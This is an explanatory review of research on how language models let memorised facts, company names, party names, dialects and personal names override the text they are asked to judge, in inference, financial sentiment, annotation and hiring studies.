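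Even large models learn flipped labels, whose meanings are reversed, less well than normal ones. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) tested models including Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. Accuracy on flipped labels rose well above chance, but the models' predictions remained less certain than with normal labels, and filling the prompt with examples did not close the gap. The models learned arbitrary labels faster than flipped ones. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed substantially more examples to adopt flipped labels for financial news than to adopt a new persona.

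The experiments suggest that whether examples override a label's usual meaning depends on both the model's size, which makes it better at learning a mapping from examples, and its training, which determines how hard the usual meaning is to override. A user who needs a category with an unusual meaning can avoid most of the conflict by labelling it with an arbitrary code and translating the code back afterwards, once they have checked that the model does not favour one code over another.

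It is less clear how current reasoning models would behave. The nearest test is in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), which gave Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 images that contradict what models learn to expect, including in a colour-naming task. Going from no examples to 16 greatly increased the probability of the correct answer, but switching on reasoning did not consistently help. The models had to answer from the image rather than from their expectations, which is easier than swapping the meanings of two words, and their reasoning was limited to 1,024 tokens.

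With text, *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) found that enough examples can shift step-by-step answers away from prior knowledge, while misleading examples make the answers unstable. GPT-6 Astra scored near-perfectly in Wu and Xiao's tests, which shows that a frontier model can use a familiar word in a new sense when the prompt states that sense. Inferring the new sense from contradictory examples is harder, so it is safer to both state it and give examples.

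## When memory of a claim or a company replaces the text

A model can understand every category and still answer from memory instead of from the text. This is a problem whenever the answer should depend only on the text. For example, an editor may ask whether a report supports a claim, and a true claim can still be missing from the report. An analyst who asks whether a headline is good news for a company wants an answer based on the headline, not the company's record. Researchers have studied the first problem as natural language inference, and economists have studied the second.

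### Does the passage support the statement?

In natural language inference, a model decides whether one statement, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is. In a standard example, "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", but not the reverse, because a company can own something it created.

A model shows attestation bias when it judges that a text supports a statement because it remembers the statement as true. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B for this bias. They used 1,784 pairs of short sentences from the Levy/Holt dataset. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis that relate the same two things in different ways, and in half of the pairs the premise entails the hypothesis. To find out what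 a model remembered, the researchers showed it the hypothesis alone and asked whether the statement was true, false or unknown.

They then gave each premise a random new verb phrase and kept the names. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas", which entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", might become "George Bush resided in Texas", which does not. The right answer for nearly every altered pair is therefore "no", whether or not the hypothesis is true. GPT-3.5 wrongly answered "yes" for 41.3% of the pairs whose hypothesis it remembered as true and 18.8% of the others. LLaMA was 1.9 times as likely to make this mistake when it remembered the hypothesis as true, and PaLM was 2.0 times as likely. The real error rates are somewhat lower, because 9.6% of the random premises happened to entail the hypothesis.

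When the prompt asked GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true, its error rates fell only slightly, to 39.0% and 17.6%.

### Replacing the names

If a model recognises a claim by the names in it, changing the names should change its answers. McKenna and colleagues replaced the names with placeholders, as in "location X exports tons of food Y", or with other real names of the same type. These replacements don't affect the right answer. The table shows GPT-3.5's results. The last two columns can be calculated from precision and recall because half of the pairs are entailments.

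| Names in the sentences | Precision | Recall | Answers "entails" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.4% | 92.3% | 74% | 68% |
| Placeholders | 65.1% | 75.7% | 58% | 68% |
| Random rare names | 65.5% | 66.5% | 51% | 66% |
| Random common names | 68.8% | 55.3% | 40% | 65% |

Recall fell sharply, which McKenna and colleagues take as evidence that names work like an index to the model's memory. But accuracy barely changed. The original names mainly made GPT-3.5 more likely to answer yes, so it found more of the real entailments and also accepted more false ones. All three models had lower recall with common names than with rare ones, perhaps because a model trained on a lot of text about Helsinki is more likely to reject the claim that Helsinki exports Granny Smith apples.

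Although accuracy stayed stable, GPT-3.5 performed very differently on two kinds of pair. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, it scored 85.0 on easy pairs, where its memory of the hypothesis favored the right answer, and 10.8 on difficult pairs, where its memory favored the wrong one. Replacing names with placeholders reduced this bias, but it lowered the easy score to 67.1 and raised the difficult score only to 18.8. GPT-4 was also weak on the difficult pairs in a smaller test, with an F1 score of 67.6. Always answering yes would have scored 62.0.

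### Common words as a cue

Masking also exposed a bias toward answering "yes" when the hypothesis used more common wording than the premise. With placeholders and random premises, such wording made a wrong "yes" 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely. The cue often works because general words tend to be more common than specific ones. For example, anyone who sprints also runs, and "run" is the more common word. But the cue misleads when the more common phrase doesn't follow from the rarer one.

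Reducing one bias can increase the other. When McKenna and colleagues masked the names, the models' average loss on pairs where word frequency was misleading grew from 10.1 to 16.1 points.

*LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) found the frequency bias in newer models too, including Llama 3 and a small model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Llama 3 8B had an AUC of 74.0 on pairs where word frequency pointed to the right answer and 61.7 on pairs where it pointed to the wrong one. Fine-tuning on inference examples raised the first score to 85.2 but the second only to 62.5. Across four models, the gap between the two scores was 8 to 14 points before fine-tuning and 16 to 25 points after it.

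Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, designed counterfactual but logically valid training examples to reduce attestation bias, since a model cannot answer from memory if the statements are untrue. However, this remedy can evidently strengthen another bias.

### Turning the bias to use

*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that attestation bias does harm mainly when the model hasn't memorized the premise as true. If a premise is true and entails the hypothesis, the hypothesis is also true, so a model that relies only on memory of the hypothesis will often be right. If the premise is that an obscure place exports oatmeal cookies, the model has no memory of either the premise or the hypothesis, and it may reject a valid inference.

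Their remedy is to have the model change the names in such a premise to make several true statements it has memorized, answer the inference question for each, and combine the answers. Suppose the question is whether "A bought B" entails "A owns B". The model might use Facebook and Instagram, Microsoft and LinkedIn, and Disney and Pixar, and in each case it can recall that A owns B. For the reverse question, it might use Google and Gmail. Google owns Gmail but did not buy it, so the combined answer moves towards "no". The model can answer both questions correctly by recalling facts alone.

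The method improved inference with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, but it worsened the frequency bias. It can also support invalid inferences, because it tests whether two things go together in the cases a model remembers. For example, every US president so far has been a man, so every remembered case would support the inference from "X was president" to "X is a man".

### Inference in newer models

Models trained to reason now do very well when logic openly conflicts with belief. On *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of syllogisms (short formal arguments) with this conflict, GPT-4o was right about 80% of the time, Qwen3-32B about 99%, and GPT-5-mini up to 99.7%. Results still depended on the prompt and how much the model reasoned. Syllogisms are also much easier to recognise as logic exercises than paragraphs in a medical article.

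Current models can also judge from a text when they have no memory of it. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) built new inference questions from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, which none of their eight models could have seen in training. Some benchmarks contain giveaways, such as a "not" in hypotheses that contradict the premise, so they prepared 148 questions without the best-known giveaways. The models answered 93% to 98% of these questions correctly.

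The same study shows that a high score may reveal little about whether a model has used the evidence it was given. BioASQ contains yes-or-no questions about biomedicine, with passages that provide the answers. When the researchers removed the passages from 1,519 questions, six models kept 64% to 89% of their advantage over chance. There was no sign that the models had memorised the benchmark, so they were most likely using general biomedical knowledge. That is fine for a doctor who just wants the answer, but it is a problem for a reviewer who needs to know whether one particular trial supports a treatment, because the trial may contradict what the model learned in training.

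Neither study repeats the random-premise test, so neither shows how often a current model would mistake a remembered claim for a supported one. Users also can't easily tell from an answer whether the model relied on memory instead of the documents in the prompt. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) tested ways to detect this. Methods that used only the output were barely better than chance, with AUCs of 0.55 to 0.60. Classifiers that also read the models' internal activity reached 0.71 to 0.95, but users of most commercial models can't access that activity.

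### Good news or a good company?

The headline "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow" is neither good nor bad news. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023) uses it to illustrate two ways a model could get it wrong. If the model remembers that the results were poor, it may answer "bad". This is look-ahead bias, or judging a past document with knowledge of what happened after it was written. If the model doesn't remember the results but knows that Google generally did well in 2019, it may answer "good". This is the distraction effect, in which general knowledge about an entity changes how the model reads a text that mentions it.

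When someone tests a trading strategy on old news, look-ahead bias makes the strategy seem more profitable than it could have been at the time. The distraction effect can raise or lower the profit, and it can persist with new headlines, because the model's training text will still include information about Google's past.

Glasserman and Lin measured the two together by asking GPT-3.5 whether headlines from 2015 to 2022 were good or bad for a company's share price in the short term, with "unknown" as a third option. The model's training data ended in September 2021, so it did not cover the last 15 months of that period. One set had 129,431 headlines from the web about 6,723 companies of all sizes. The other had 181,908 Thomson Reuters headlines about large companies in the S&P 500 index. A simulated strategy, which ignored trading costs, bought shares on good news, bet against them on bad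 news, and held each position for about a day.

The researchers then replaced each company's name with "Blahblahblah" and ran the strategy again. They also replaced abbreviations and up to 20 products or services per company, such as "Xbox" for Microsoft. The table shows the average daily return in basis points (hundredths of a percent). The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if masking made no difference.

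| Headlines | Period | With names | Masked | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies | Within training period | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
| Companies of all sizes | Within training period | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
| Large companies | After training period | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |
| Companies of all sizes | After training period | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |

In the top two rows, the masked headlines earned more than those that identified the company. This is surprising because a model whose training data covers what happened next should do better when it can tell which company a headline is about. The result is clearest for large companies, which presumably appeared most often in GPT-3.5's training data.

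Glasserman and Lin reason that:

**effect of showing the name = look-ahead bias + distraction effect**

For large companies, showing the name lowered the return by 3.10 basis points, from 13.84 to 10.74. Knowing the next price movement can only help, so look-ahead bias should not lower the return. The distraction effect must then have lowered it by at least 3.10 basis points.

This argument depends on defining look-ahead bias narrowly, as knowledge of what happened immediately after the headline. Knowledge of later events counts as distraction, and it can also mislead the model. When Pfizer agreed to buy Allergan for $160 billion, GPT-3.5 called the headline bad for Allergan but the masked version good. Allergan's shares rose 6% at first, then fell 15% six months later when the deal collapsed. GPT-3.5 may have remembered the collapse, though one example is not enough to establish that.

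### How strong is the surprise?

Glasserman and Lin attribute the lower returns partly to overconfidence. When GPT-3.5 could see the company's name, it sometimes made a wrong call on a headline that it rated neutral with the name masked. For large companies within the training period, these calls lost 138 basis points on average. In the opposite case, when it made a wrong call only on the masked headline, the average loss was 91 basis points.

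But names also led to correct calls that the masked version missed. These calls earned 141 basis points on average and were slightly more frequent than the wrong ones, at 5.2% of headlines against 5.0%. Weighting every outcome in the published breakdown by its frequency reverses the result, giving a return of roughly 3.9 basis points per headline with names and 2.9 without.

The two calculations can disagree because the trading strategy gives every day equal weight, however many headlines it has. Masking also did better for large companies in a regression that controlled for company and date, so the advantage is not just a product of the trading rule. Still, the evidence that GPT-3.5 gained little from knowing the company is stronger than the evidence that it read the news better without the name.

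### Asking the model what happened next

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured memory of the outcome directly. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a company's name, its stock market symbol and a date, with no news at all, and asked whether the share price went up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". Its lookahead propensity is:

**lookahead propensity = P(up) + P(down)**

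A value near 1 means the model picks a direction, and a value near 0 means it answers "unknown". On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. When asked only about Kodak on 29 July, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

The model's average propensity to commit to an answer was about 0.88 in 2020. In 2024, after its training data ended, the propensity was below 0.0001 on all 7,806 company-days. This drop is good evidence that the question measures memory. A committed answer can still be wrong, but the remembered direction did help predict returns on the half of company-days with the highest propensity. It had no detectable value on the other half.

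The researchers then asked the same model to rate 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023 as bad (−1), neutral (0) or good (+1). They estimated how much the next day's return rose with each step in the rating:

**extra return per step = 0.141 + 0.162 × lookahead propensity**

When the model had no memory of the day, a step from neutral to good was associated with an extra return of 0.141 percentage points. The extra return was more than twice as high, at 0.303 points, when the model seemed certain of the outcome.

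Some of this increase may have nothing to do with memory. The days a model remembers tend to be days with big news, when prices move further and a correct reading of the headline earns more. The regression controls for the company and the date, but not for how important each story was. In 2024 the link between propensity and the strength of the signal was no longer statistically significant, but propensity was so close to zero for every headline that the test could hardly have found a link. The doubling is therefore a reason to suspect that memory contributed, but not a reliable estimate of how much it added.

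The model's ratings still predicted returns in 2024, so memory was not its only source of skill. Each step up in rating went with an extra 0.436 points of return, more than in the earlier period.

How much a model remembers depends heavily on the outcome it is asked to predict. In a second task, Gao and colleagues had the model use transcripts of companies' earnings calls to predict their investment spending two quarters later. When asked about the spending without a transcript, the model had a propensity above 0.5 for only 2.1% of company-quarters. Its signal was again stronger where propensity was high, but the difference was smaller than in the first task.

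### How both results can hold

The two findings, that names lowered returns in one study and that memory was associated with a stronger signal in the other, can both hold because the studies made different comparisons. Glasserman and Lin compared named with masked headlines, averaging over remembered and forgotten days. Gao and colleagues kept the names and compared days the model seemed to remember with days it did not.

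An invented example shows how both patterns can appear in the same data. Suppose the model remembers the outcome for a fifth of the headlines. The figures are returns in basis points:

| | Share of headlines | With names | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome remembered | 20% | 20 | 14 |
| Outcome not remembered | 80% | 10 | 14 |
| Average | | 12 | 14 |

With company names included, the signal is twice as strong when the model remembers the outcome. But names reduce the average return from 14 to 12, because the loss from distraction on the other 80% of headlines exceeds the gain from memory on the 20%. In such a case, a researcher who saw only the averages might conclude that there was no look-ahead bias, even though it inflated a fifth of the results.

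Nobody has shown that this explanation is correct. The two studies used different models, years and news sources, and Llama 3.3 may have memorized more than GPT-3.5. A study could test the explanation by rating the same headlines with and without names, then splitting them by lookahead propensity.

### What masking removes and what it leaves

Masking takes little effort and works with any model, but the remaining words often identify the company. After Glasserman and Lin removed "Microsoft" and "Xbox" from one headline, it still mentioned the game *Halo Infinite*. In a headline about merger talks between the chipmakers AMD and Xilinx, their program hid the name of the company in question but not the other. An unusual event or an exact figure can identify a company just as well.

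Gao and colleagues call masking ineffective. They cite 2025 work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which models reproduced past economic figures almost exactly, and neither masking nor instructions prevented it. But Gao and colleagues' own argument relies on an equation that assumes the contamination remains, and their main analysis doesn't test masked headlines. Their recall question gives the model a name and a date, so removing both should block at least some of the recall.

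Removing more text would reduce the leaks but also destroy content. Glasserman and Lin first tried a standard tool that finds names automatically, and it often deleted important parts of the headline. Even perfect masking of names can remove useful knowledge. In the period after GPT-3.5's training data ended, betting against companies of all sizes earned 22.99 basis points a day with names in the headlines and 10.02 without them (p = 0.075). One explanation they offer is that the shares of some small companies are hard to borrow, which makes it harder to bet against them and weakens the reaction to bad news. A model might have learned which companies these are.

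This loss matters for predicting share prices, but not for judging how positive a headline sounds. People's names raise a further problem because they can also signal a social group.

### Later documents and models trained on dated text

Testing only on documents written after the training cutoff rules out look-ahead bias without changing the text, but it leaves little data. Glasserman and Lin had about 1,700 trading days within GPT-3.5's training period and only 314 after it. For large companies, the advantage of masking was 6.16 basis points in the later period and 3.10 in the earlier one, yet the evidence for the larger figure was weaker. Each new model also has a later cutoff, so researchers have to wait for new data again.

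Another option is to train a model only on text from before a certain date, which makes every later year available for testing. Kelly, Malamud, Schwab and Xu trained such a model in 2026, according to Gao and colleagues, with 4 billion weights and a trillion tokens of text filtered by date. Training one is expensive, and the result is far smaller than the models most people use, so a good score from it is weak evidence of how well a larger commercial model would do.

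Neither approach removes the distraction effect. A model trained on nothing later than 2018 would still have learned that Google was successful, and could still classify an announcement of its 2019 results as good news for that reason. To test how well a model relies on the text itself, a researcher can mask the names in documents written after the training cutoff. The bottom two rows of Glasserman and Lin's results show results from this test. Masking seemed to help in the sample of large companies and to hurt in the sample of companies of all sizes, but neither difference was statistically significant at the 5% level.

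## Stereotypes and cues about who is speaking

A person's name, a dialect or the name of a political party can point to a social group and activate associations that the model formed in training. If a party's name mostly appeared near hostile remarks about immigrants in the training data, the model is more likely to read the party's next statement as hostile. In the odds formula, the cue changes the prior odds, while the evidence from the rest of the text stays the same. Researchers measure this effect by changing only the cue and checking whether the label changes.

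### One statement, several parties

In 2018, the political scientists Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer had ten people label 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers removed all party names, then added one of four names, or none, at random. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" could become "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". The coders judged statements more positively when they carried the name of the left-wing Greens and more negatively when they carried the name of the far-right Freedom Party (FPÖ). The names of the centre-left Social Democrats (SPÖ) and the centre-right People's Party (ÖVP) had no detectable effect.

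In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Each model received the coders' instructions and labelled every statement ten times under each of the five conditions. Adding the Greens' name raised the probability of a "positive" label by 13.9 percentage points, and adding the SPÖ's raised it by 6.7. The FPÖ's name lowered it by 15.9 points and made "negative" 17.2 points more likely. The ÖVP's name also pushed labels towards "negative", but the effect was small and statistically significant only when the analysis allowed for differences between statements. The models therefore reacted to the centrist parties as well as to those at the extremes.

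The models also seemed to react more strongly than people did. In one analysis, the Greens' name made human coders 22 points more likely to label a middling statement positive, and the models 45.6 points more likely. (The second figure exceeds the 13.9-point average because many statements are too clear for a party name to change their label.) Some of this gap may reflect the models' consistency, since people disagree more about unclear statements, which dilutes the effect of a cue. *LLMs as annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2025), the published version of the study, reports that GPT-4o changed 18% of its labels from neutral to positive when the SPÖ's name appeared, and none from neutral to negative. The human coders changed similar shares in each direction, so their changes would largely cancel out in a total, while GPT-4o's would make the total more positive.

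The effect depended on the topic. The researchers added the same party names to 200 statements from parliamentary debates and press releases, most of them about less divisive issues. Some models judged the statements slightly more or less negatively when any party was named, but which party it was no longer mattered. The shifts on immigration therefore probably came from what the models had learned about each party's position on it.

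Whether using that knowledge is a mistake depends on the question, as with the hauliers' association. It can help with an unclear statement such as "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants", which could be a promise or a threat.

### Which source a model follows

The name of a source can also settle a disagreement between two texts. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, buildings and organisations. One table might give one nationality for a woman called Sarah Kim, and a second table another. The researchers attributed each table to an invented source, such as a civil registry or a social media user, and asked for her nationality. Because everything was fictional, the models could not know which answer was right. They measured the effect of the sources as:

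**source preference = P(answer A with sources) − P(answer A without sources)**

They showed each pair in both orders so that a habit of choosing the first answer would not be mistaken for a preference for a source. All 13 models favoured a fact with a source over one without. Eleven favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Larger newspapers and accounts with more followers also had an advantage, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

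Trusting a registry over an anonymous account on someone's nationality is sensible, but simply repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the models' preference. Fine-tuning reduced this repetition effect by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

The models' answers about which source was more credible did not reliably predict which source they favoured in practice. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference pointed the same way as the one in practice but was stronger. In 38, it pointed the opposite way. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favoured facts from younger people over facts from older ones, but chose older people when asked who was more credible.

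Stating the author's nationality can also change how a model judges a text. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, had four models assess 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. The models gave very similar verdicts when the prompt said nothing about the author. When the prompt attributed the same statements to a Chinese person, all four models agreed with them less. The drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model.

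### The same words in a dialect

Dialect reveals something about a writer without any explicit label. For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 35 short texts (15 self-introductions and 20 messages), each with the same content in standard American English and in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety with its own consistent grammar. Nineteen models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered yes-or-no questions about the texts. The table shows how much more or less often they answered "yes" for the AAVE version, in percentage points.

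| Question | Average change | Models that shifted this way |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77.4 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −68.8 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person hireable? | −30.5 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person intelligent? | −17.9 | 16 of 19 |
| Does the text express anger? | +15.3 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9.1 | 18 of 19 |

The largest change, in professionalism, is the hardest to interpret because many workplaces expect standard English, so a model that labels a dialect text unprofessional may accurately reflect that convention. No such convention justifies rating the same message as more toxic, or its author as less intelligent, when it is written in dialect. The toxicity result comes from only 20 messages, but it matches earlier findings that classifiers flag this dialect too often. A website that used such a model for moderation would remove more harmless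 messages by speakers of the dialect.

The prestige of a variety of English seems to affect models' associations, as does the race of its speakers. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models with adjectives relevant to housing decisions. The models associated both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English. Standard Nigerian English, which is prestigious in Nigeria, reversed this pattern in some contexts.

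Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found similar effects where race was not involved. They took 350 Wikipedia texts in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, and translated them into standard German. Ten models compared the writer of a dialect text with the writer of its translation. In one task, the model had to send one of them to a recruiter for jobs such as psychiatrist and the other to a recruiter for jobs such as farmworker. The score was:

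**bias = (stereotyped choices − opposite choices) ÷ all choices**

GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on tasks about education, which means it made the stereotyped choice about 95% of the time. This doesn't show a strong belief, because the task allowed no ties and a model that leaned only slightly towards the stereotype could choose it every time. The same model might hardly change its label if it saw one letter on its own.

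To check whether the models simply treated dialect as bad spelling, the researchers scrambled about half of the words in the standard texts. The models showed less bias against the scrambled texts than against real dialect on every trait except friendliness. In all 22 comparisons of decisions about dialect texts that showed a significant difference, the larger model was more biased than the smaller one from the same family. This may be because larger models recognise the dialects better and have learned the stereotypes about them more thoroughly.

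### Names on job applications

Economists have long tested employers for discrimination by sending out matching CVs under different names. In the largest American experiment, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 big companies. The companies called back applicants with distinctively White names 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. Software now makes some of these decisions. In June 2026, a federal judge ruled that Workday, whose screening software many large American companies use, must face claims that it discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

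In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to invite job candidates to a phone interview. They used 24,024 pairs of profiles for 6,006 real job adverts, and the profiles in each pair differed only in the candidate's name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the newest, had no significant gap for race or gender.

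The researchers see a change between generations of models, probably due to later training by developers. The direction of the later results is well supported, but the only earlier model in the comparison is GPT-3.5, from 2023.

A small average gap can also hide many changed decisions. Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers to the two candidates in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. The published gap implies that it favoured the Black name in about 2,180 of these pairs and the White name in about 1,460. The name changed the answer in all of them, but race does not explain every case, because a borderline application might get a different answer with any change of name.

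More realistic prompts can widen the gap between groups. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, treated groups almost equally in a simple hiring test when the prompt told them to avoid bias. They then kept that instruction and added a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or a requirement to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these additions, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White candidates and women over men.

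Comparing ratings between groups, such as men and women, can miss an effect that names have on both. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) also compared CVs with names to identical CVs without them. Adding either a male or a female name lowered one Gemini version's rating of an underqualified candidate and raised one Claude version's rating of a well-qualified candidate.

Hiring may be an unusual case. Törnberg also inserted names into 211 short biographies and had the same 19 models judge 39 qualities. All 19 rated people with Arab names more hireable than people with White names, by 7.6 points on average, and people with Black names more hireable by 3.1 points. But 18 of the 19 rated people with Black names less self-disciplined, by 6.0 points. The models rated people with Asian names more intelligent and less confident. Most of the effects were small, and only 116 of the 2,964 combinations of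 model, quality and group passed the study's significance test, so the agreement between models is more persuasive than any single figure.

### Rejecting a stereotype and still applying it

The same models that favoured minority names for hiring rated speakers of African American English 30.5 points less hireable. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the kind of bias that auditors look for first. An auditor can easily compare two names on the same CV, but a penalty for dialect is harder to notice. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has confirmed it, and the developers' training data is not public.

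A similar explanation may account for models that reject a stereotype when asked about it and then apply it. Bai and colleagues demonstrated this behavior in 2025 with a word association test, which Hills (2025) describes in *Could you be wrong*. The prompt gives two names and a list of words, and the model assigns one of the names to each word. Most of the models they tested passed explicit bias tests but produced racist or sexist pairings in the word association test. When Hills gave GPT-4o the names Sara and John, it assigned all seven words about home and family to Sara and all seven about work to John.

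Training a model to reject prejudiced statements teaches it how to answer that kind of question. It doesn't necessarily remove the association between the name Sara and words such as "wedding", which the model learned from a vast amount of ordinary text. That association can still determine the answer when a prompt asks the model to pair words or decide who should get which job, because such prompts don't resemble the questions used in that training.

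The word test alone, however, is weak evidence of prejudice. The listed words divide clearly into home and work, and the prompt gives no other information about the two people, so a model could reasonably conclude that the user wants the conventional pairing. The dialect and CV experiments are more informative because the model has to judge a person and has other evidence to use.

The contrast between open and hidden cues also has exceptions. In the German study, models usually showed more bias when told that someone writes in a dialect than when shown a text in that dialect. On the decision tasks, this was true in 88% of the 52 comparisons with a significant difference. Bui and colleagues note that safety training often focuses on race and gender and has mostly overlooked dialect. If so, models may not have been trained to reject stereotypes about dialect speakers, even when the prompt names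 the dialect.

Drawing on word definitions does not seem to weaken these associations in language models either. In *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026) built networks of related words from free associations and from dictionary-style definitions. Gender bias was lower in the definition networks for people, but there was no consistent difference between the two types of network for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison is not quite even, since the human definitions came from WordNet, a dictionary database whose editors had time to word them carefully.

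### Exaggerated differences between groups

Models can also overstate how much groups differ. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) showed people abstract art and inkblots and asked what came to mind. They asked other people to predict what members of a group, such as Republicans or Democrats, would see in the same images. GPT-4o mini and a version of Llama 3.2 did both tasks, answering the first as a member of a group.

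Another model then tried to tell from the words alone which of two groups each answer belonged to. If it could do no better than 50%, the answers of the two groups were indistinguishable to it. These are the results when Llama sorted the answers:

| Groups | People: own answers | People: predictions | GPT-4o mini: in role | GPT-4o mini: predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and Democrats | 46.0% | 57.4% | 54.0% | 83.8% |
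| Women and men | 48.9% | 63.8% | 50.7% | 71.0% |
| City and country people | 49.0% | 67.0% | 52.7% | 94.4% |
| Introverts and extroverts | 54.9% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 99.6% |
| Morning and night people | 50.8% | 71.8% | 59.1% | 79.9% |

People's own answers hardly revealed which group they belonged to. Their predictions moderately exaggerated the differences between groups, and GPT-4o mini's predictions exaggerated them far more in most cases. The gap was smallest for gender and for morning and night people. Llama did the sorting, so part of the gap may arise because it recognises another model's stereotypes more easily than a person's. Both models are small and dated, but fine-tuning them on real participants' answers did not solve the problem.

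A model with such associations may exaggerate the differences between groups when it classifies text. If asked whether someone from the city or the countryside wrote a text, it would treat a mention of fields as much stronger evidence than it is.

### False associations, group averages and relevant facts

Using a cue about someone's group can be right, and it can be wrong for different reasons. In an invented example, a delivery firm asks a model to sort 800 job letters by whether the writer can drive a van. Half of the writers live in a city and half in the countryside. Each letter shows the writer's address and contains hints about driving. In both groups, a label based on the hints alone is right for 70% of drivers and 70% of non-drivers.

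Suppose that 300 of the 400 country writers can drive but only 100 of the 400 city writers can. The prior odds that a writer can drive are 3 to 1 in the country and 1 to 3 in the city. Hints that point to driving multiply the odds by 7/3, and hints that point the other way multiply them by 3/7. For a city writer whose letter suggests driving, the odds are 1/3 × 7/3 = 7/9, so "cannot drive" is still more probable. For a country writer whose letter suggests the opposite, the odds are 3 × 3/7 = 9/7, so "can drive" is still more probable. A model that combines the address and the hints correctly will therefore classify every country writer as able to drive and every city writer as unable to.

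| | Hints only | Address and hints |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 560 (70%) | 600 (75%) |
| City drivers rejected | 30 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Country non-drivers accepted | 30 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Country writers labelled "can drive" | 60% | 100% |
| City writers labelled "can drive" | 40% | 0% |

This applies a true group average to individuals. It raises accuracy by five points, but no city driver can get the job, however good the letter. Accuracy counts every error equally, regardless of whom it harms. The firm has to decide whether it is acceptable to judge applicants by their group, which the law often forbids when the group is a race or a sex. Although the labels are more accurate, they would also mislead a researcher comparing the groups, because they show rates of 100% and 0% when the true rates are 75% and 25%.

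A false association is easier to detect. If 200 people in each group could drive and the model still used the odds above, it would again accept the whole country group and reject the whole city group. A test against correct labels would reveal the mistake, because the model would be right about only 400 of the 800 people, or 50%, while the hints alone would still give 70%.

A driving licence is a relevant fact because it bears directly on the question for each person, and once the firm has seen it, the address adds nothing. Membership of a group can also be a relevant fact. A doctor considering prostate cancer needs to know a patient's sex, because it determines whether the patient has a prostate. A patient's dialect has no such connection with the disease, even if the disease is more common in one region.

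The party names in the Austrian experiment could fit any of these cases. A model might be wrong about a party's position, or it might know the position but misjudge a statement that is unusual for that party. If the user asked where the speaker's party stands, the name would be the most relevant fact in the text.

### Telling the model to ignore the cue

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to ignore the cue, but this has worked poorly. Vallejo Vera and Driggers told their models not to take the party into account, but the party names still influenced the labels. With the Greens' and the SPÖ's names, the shift towards "positive" grew. In the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, the 12-point gap appeared even though every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias.

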